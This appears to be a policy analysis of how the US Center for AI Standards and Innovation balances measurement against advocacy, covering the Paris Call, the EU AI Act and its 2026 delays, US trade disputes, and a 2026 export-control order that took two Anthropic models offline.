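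The episode showed that American bargaining power comes from control over access to American models. Other governments wanted that access, and Lutnick could restrict it through export controls, which CAISI does not run. The episode also gave foreign institutes reason to worry, because they can't test a closed model without access to it. Two months earlier, Britain's institute had attracted interest from other countries by showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses.

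On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the first list of signatories, with six countries. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine.

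The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and gave the Network a role in making results more comparable. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. CAISI could accept these terms without much difficulty, since they resemble what the Network already does. Another passage fits CAISI's mandate less well because it commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The administration opposes foreign regulation of American technology, so it had an obvious reason not to endorse that commitment, although this may not have been why it stayed out.

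Six of the Network's ten members, including the United States, did not sign the text. Britain, Canada, France and Japan did. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, so some of the companies whose interests CAISI is supposed to represent accepted a text that their own government did not.

### Whether an advocate can be a trusted measurer

NIST wrote in its February statement that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and for approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". These two aims can conflict. If CAISI found that an American model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify a new testing requirement, the sort of rule Lutnick may want CAISI to oppose. Other governments therefore have some reason to doubt CAISI when it reports that an American model is safe or that a Chinese one is weak.

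The Network's other members also serve their own governments. British ministers are open about wanting influence, and France has a national AI company, Mistral, whose model the Network tested in the language exercise. But the purposes Britain's institute gives for its work in the Network don't include protecting British companies from other countries' rules. The conflict is also larger for CAISI, because so many of the leading models are American.

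A better reply is that other institutes can check CAISI's methods. The 2024 pilot is good evidence for this, since three governments found the cause of a discrepancy by sharing code and logs. But the pilot used an open model that all three could run, whereas the strongest American models are closed and CAISI's agreements with their developers keep test results confidential. The reading test also showed that an evaluator can move a score by almost ten points through legitimate choices, so an institute could favor a company without falsifying anything.

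Checking published results also doesn't address results that are never published. According to NIST's list of CAISI's releases, every model that the center has publicly assessed by name since June 2025 is Chinese. This has innocent explanations, including CAISI's duty to study adversaries' systems and its confidentiality obligations to American developers. But a foreign official who reads only the public reports will learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

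British participation makes the Kimi K3 assessment more credible than a purely American report would be, but Britain is a close ally and had little reason to object to an unflattering result for a Chinese model. A joint public test of a leading American model would be more persuasive. The American and British institutes published a joint test of an OpenAI model in December 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute.

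## "Burdensome and unnecessary" regulation and the EU AI Act

CAISI's measurement work and its advocacy are most likely to conflict over the EU AI Act, which legally requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to test them. Lutnick did not define "burdensome" or "unnecessary". Here, a rule is burdensome if complying with it takes a lot of money or time, or requires companies to disclose a lot of secret information. It is unnecessary if its aim is not worth pursuing, or if a less burdensome rule would achieve the same aim. Economists can estimate the burden, but necessity also depends on how much a society minds the harm in question, so Americans and Europeans can disagree about it without either being wrong.

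### Duties for developers of general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their developers must document each model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses this risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

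The computing threshold is easy to apply because developers know before a training run starts roughly how much computing it will take. But it is a crude measure of danger. Better methods get the same capability from less computing, so the threshold covers some fairly harmless models and will miss some dangerous ones. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. CAISI could make a good technical case for replacing the threshold with tests of capability, but that case would support improving the rule rather than abolishing it.

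Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a long drafting process with companies, copyright holders and civil society groups. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it was joining several other companies, including American ones, but still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

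The signatures suggest that most of the large American developers found the cost bearable. They don't show that the companies thought it worthwhile, because refusing to sign can bring closer scrutiny and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's annual sales. In comments to the US Trade Representative, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) put the direct cost of the AI Act, and of each of several other EU laws, at more than $100 million a year for major American technology firms. This is partly a forecast, and ICLE was asking the trade office to treat the laws as trade barriers. For comparison, $100 million is about 0.03% of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company reported for 2024, while a 3% fine would be about $10.5 billion. For the largest companies, fines and delayed products probably matter more than paperwork.

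American states are pursuing the same aim as these duties, which makes it hard to call that aim unnecessary. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. New York has a nearly identical law. The stronger American complaint is about duplication. If a developer has already tested a model with CAISI or written a framework for California, European regulators could accept much of that work instead of asking for it again.

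### Duties for high-risk systems

A separate part of the Act covers AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or assisting in surgery. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight and assess each system before selling it. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives an estimated cost of about €29,300 a year for each system. This is only a rough guide, because it is close to a figure from a 2021 study for the Commission that was published before lawmakers settled the Act's text. The cost is trivial for Microsoft but could hurt a small company with several products, and many such companies are European.

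The European Commission argues that the AI Act is necessary because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to show unfair treatment. The Commission's *AI Act* describes existing legislation as giving some protection but not enough. Some Europeans disagree with how the Act responds. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes it for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. CAISI would therefore find allies in Europe for the American objection to this part of the Act.

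### Why an ISO vote does not settle EU law

Providers of high-risk systems were supposed to have harmonised standards setting out in technical detail what the Act requires. The Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Experts from European countries draft the text in a joint committee, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks it against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the matching legal requirement. A company may ignore the standard, but then has to prove compliance another way.

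These standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest. The subject is probably part of the difficulty, because a test for respect for fundamental rights is much harder to write than a test for the strength of a cable. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not yet requested standards by October. The code of practice is used in their place, but it gives no presumption of compliance.

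CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC text as a European standard, and often do. But European national bodies must first vote for the text, which ANSI cannot do, and the Commission must approve it if it is to carry the legal presumption. That approval isn't automatic. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to other people, so the European committee wrote its own standard on quality management. Even if SC 42 adopts an American proposal, following the resulting standard may not be enough for an American company selling hiring software in France.

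American companies can take part by having their European subsidiaries send experts to the national bodies. A federal office such as CAISI cannot do this, so it would have to persuade the Europeans with good technical work.

### Which European laws Washington attacked

Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned against strict AI regulation, but the European laws he named covered data protection and online content. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes and rules that hurt American technology companies. The White House's accompanying fact sheet named the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other online harms.

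The clearest American attack on the AI Act came in April 2025. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments that they should not adopt the code of practice in its current form. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) added that, in the letter, the Mission called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the whole Act and offered EU officials the help of American technology experts. CAISI could do a good job of supplying such experts, but Lutnick did not create it until about six weeks later.

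The Commission went ahead with the code, although the text changed. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. Google later said the final version was closer to what Europe's economy needed than the first. Company lobbying may have achieved more than the letter did. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an official in the Commission's AI Office said that American companies' attitude to the code had not changed under the new US administration.

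The US Trade Representative also included the AI Act in its 2025 catalogue of foreign trade barriers, which the industry group NetChoice welcomed. The catalogue is a poor guide to whether a rule is necessary. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects that the 2026 edition labels other countries' digital policies as barriers simply because large technology companies dislike them.

After that, trade officials concentrated on other laws. In their joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU specifically committed not to charge online services for using telecom networks, but the statement did not mention the AI Act. On 24 November, Lutnick said in Brussels that the United States could ease its steel and aluminum tariffs if the EU took a more balanced approach to digital rules, and he urged the EU to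 settle its cases against American technology companies. Those cases had to be under other laws, because the Commission could not fine a model developer under the AI Act until August 2026.

In December 2025 the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Its list included the French AI developer Mistral, but the dispute was about digital taxes and commerce, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The Digital Markets Act then became the main target. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed in April 2026 that he was discussing it with the European Commission. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) set out a plan for a trade investigation if the talks failed.

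In July 2026 American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. Ambassador Greer complained about the fine, the Digital Markets Act and a loan to Airbus, but not about the AI Act (USTR, 2026, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*). Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices the next day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The 15% tariff on EU goods that USTR proposed in November was based instead on European manufacturing practices (Financial News, 2026, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*).

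There is no public record of CAISI acting against the AI Act, whether through a letter, a filing or a technical critique. CAISI has no trade powers, though it may have advised trade officials in private. The public campaign against the Act itself was strongest before CAISI existed, and other offices ran it.

EU officials reply that Europe's digital rules are its own affair and apply to every company in its market, wherever it comes from. The second claim is true of the AI Act's text. The systemic-risk duties fall mostly on American companies because they train most of the largest models, but the same duties would apply to Mistral or a Chinese developer whose model passed the threshold. The claim that the rules are Europe's own affair is somewhat weaker, since they affect how foreign companies design products for the whole world. Still, governments, including that of the United States, routinely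 set conditions for selling cars and medicines in their territory.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU softened the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

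Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved most rules for AI in machinery into the separate machinery law, and weakened a duty to train staff. But they made some rules stricter. A ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent applies from December 2026, and the Commission's AI Office gained more power over systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. Google and OpenAI both sell such systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time.

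American pressure, European industry and late standards could each have caused the delay. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken AI rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Commission officials had been in contact with the administration about changes to the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In the law enacting the delay, the EU blames late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which it says made compliance costlier than expected. Legislators would be unlikely to admit to foreign pressure in a legal text, but the deadlines were in fact missed.

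The EU's choice of what to postpone is better evidence. The US Mission had attacked the code of practice and thus the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to American frontier developers. The EU left those rules in force, as the law firm Steptoe points out, and the Commission's power to fine model developers took effect on schedule in August 2026. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, where missing standards caused the problem and European companies had much to gain from a delay. Late standards were therefore probably the main cause of the postponement, with European industry adding urgency. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act, but Lutnick's offer on metal tariffs can't have prompted the proposal, because the Commission had published it five days earlier.

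### When Washington restricted American models

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and they were offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

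The order was burdensome, but it is hard to judge whether it was necessary, because it was unclear whether anyone had independently checked Amazon's finding or whether Anthropic could have fixed the problem while the models stayed online. Its legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export controls, but lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, but under a published procedure that gives the developer a chance to respond.

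CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Another Commerce bureau, which runs export controls, issued the order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the bureau acted before the government could have set up the voluntary testing in Trump's executive order of that month. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of the models' return, the administration was discussing voluntary release standards with developers, including benchmarks, timelines and who should get access at home and abroad.

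Later in July, the White House was considering an industry-funded body to vet frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let such a body judge international standards.

This history undermines the broadest American objection, that governments should not examine frontier models before or after release. An administration that takes a model offline over a security flaw and then negotiates release standards evidently thinks some oversight is necessary. Its defenders can answer that an emergency national security measure differs from permanent duties covering copyright and documentation, and that the American standards would be voluntary. The objection to duplicated work still holds, because a developer that has to satisfy the US government before a release has more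 reason to resent repeating the work for the EU.

Opposition to foreign control explains much but not all of the rest. In December 2025 Trump also ordered federal action against state AI laws, so the administration seems to dislike AI rules that it does not control, including American ones. It is also wary of its own rules. Trump rejected a 90-day review of new models because he feared it would stifle innovation, and accepted a 30-day review instead. Europeans can also object to foreign control, because they lost access to two models through an American decision in which they had no say.

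Congress may make the American position harder to explain. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require developers to report safety incidents and their efforts to reduce risks to CAISI's director. CAISI would also license independent auditors of large models, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. If the bill passed and CAISI were still charged with opposing burdensome foreign regulation, it would oversee duties in the United States similar to some it might have to oppose in Europe.
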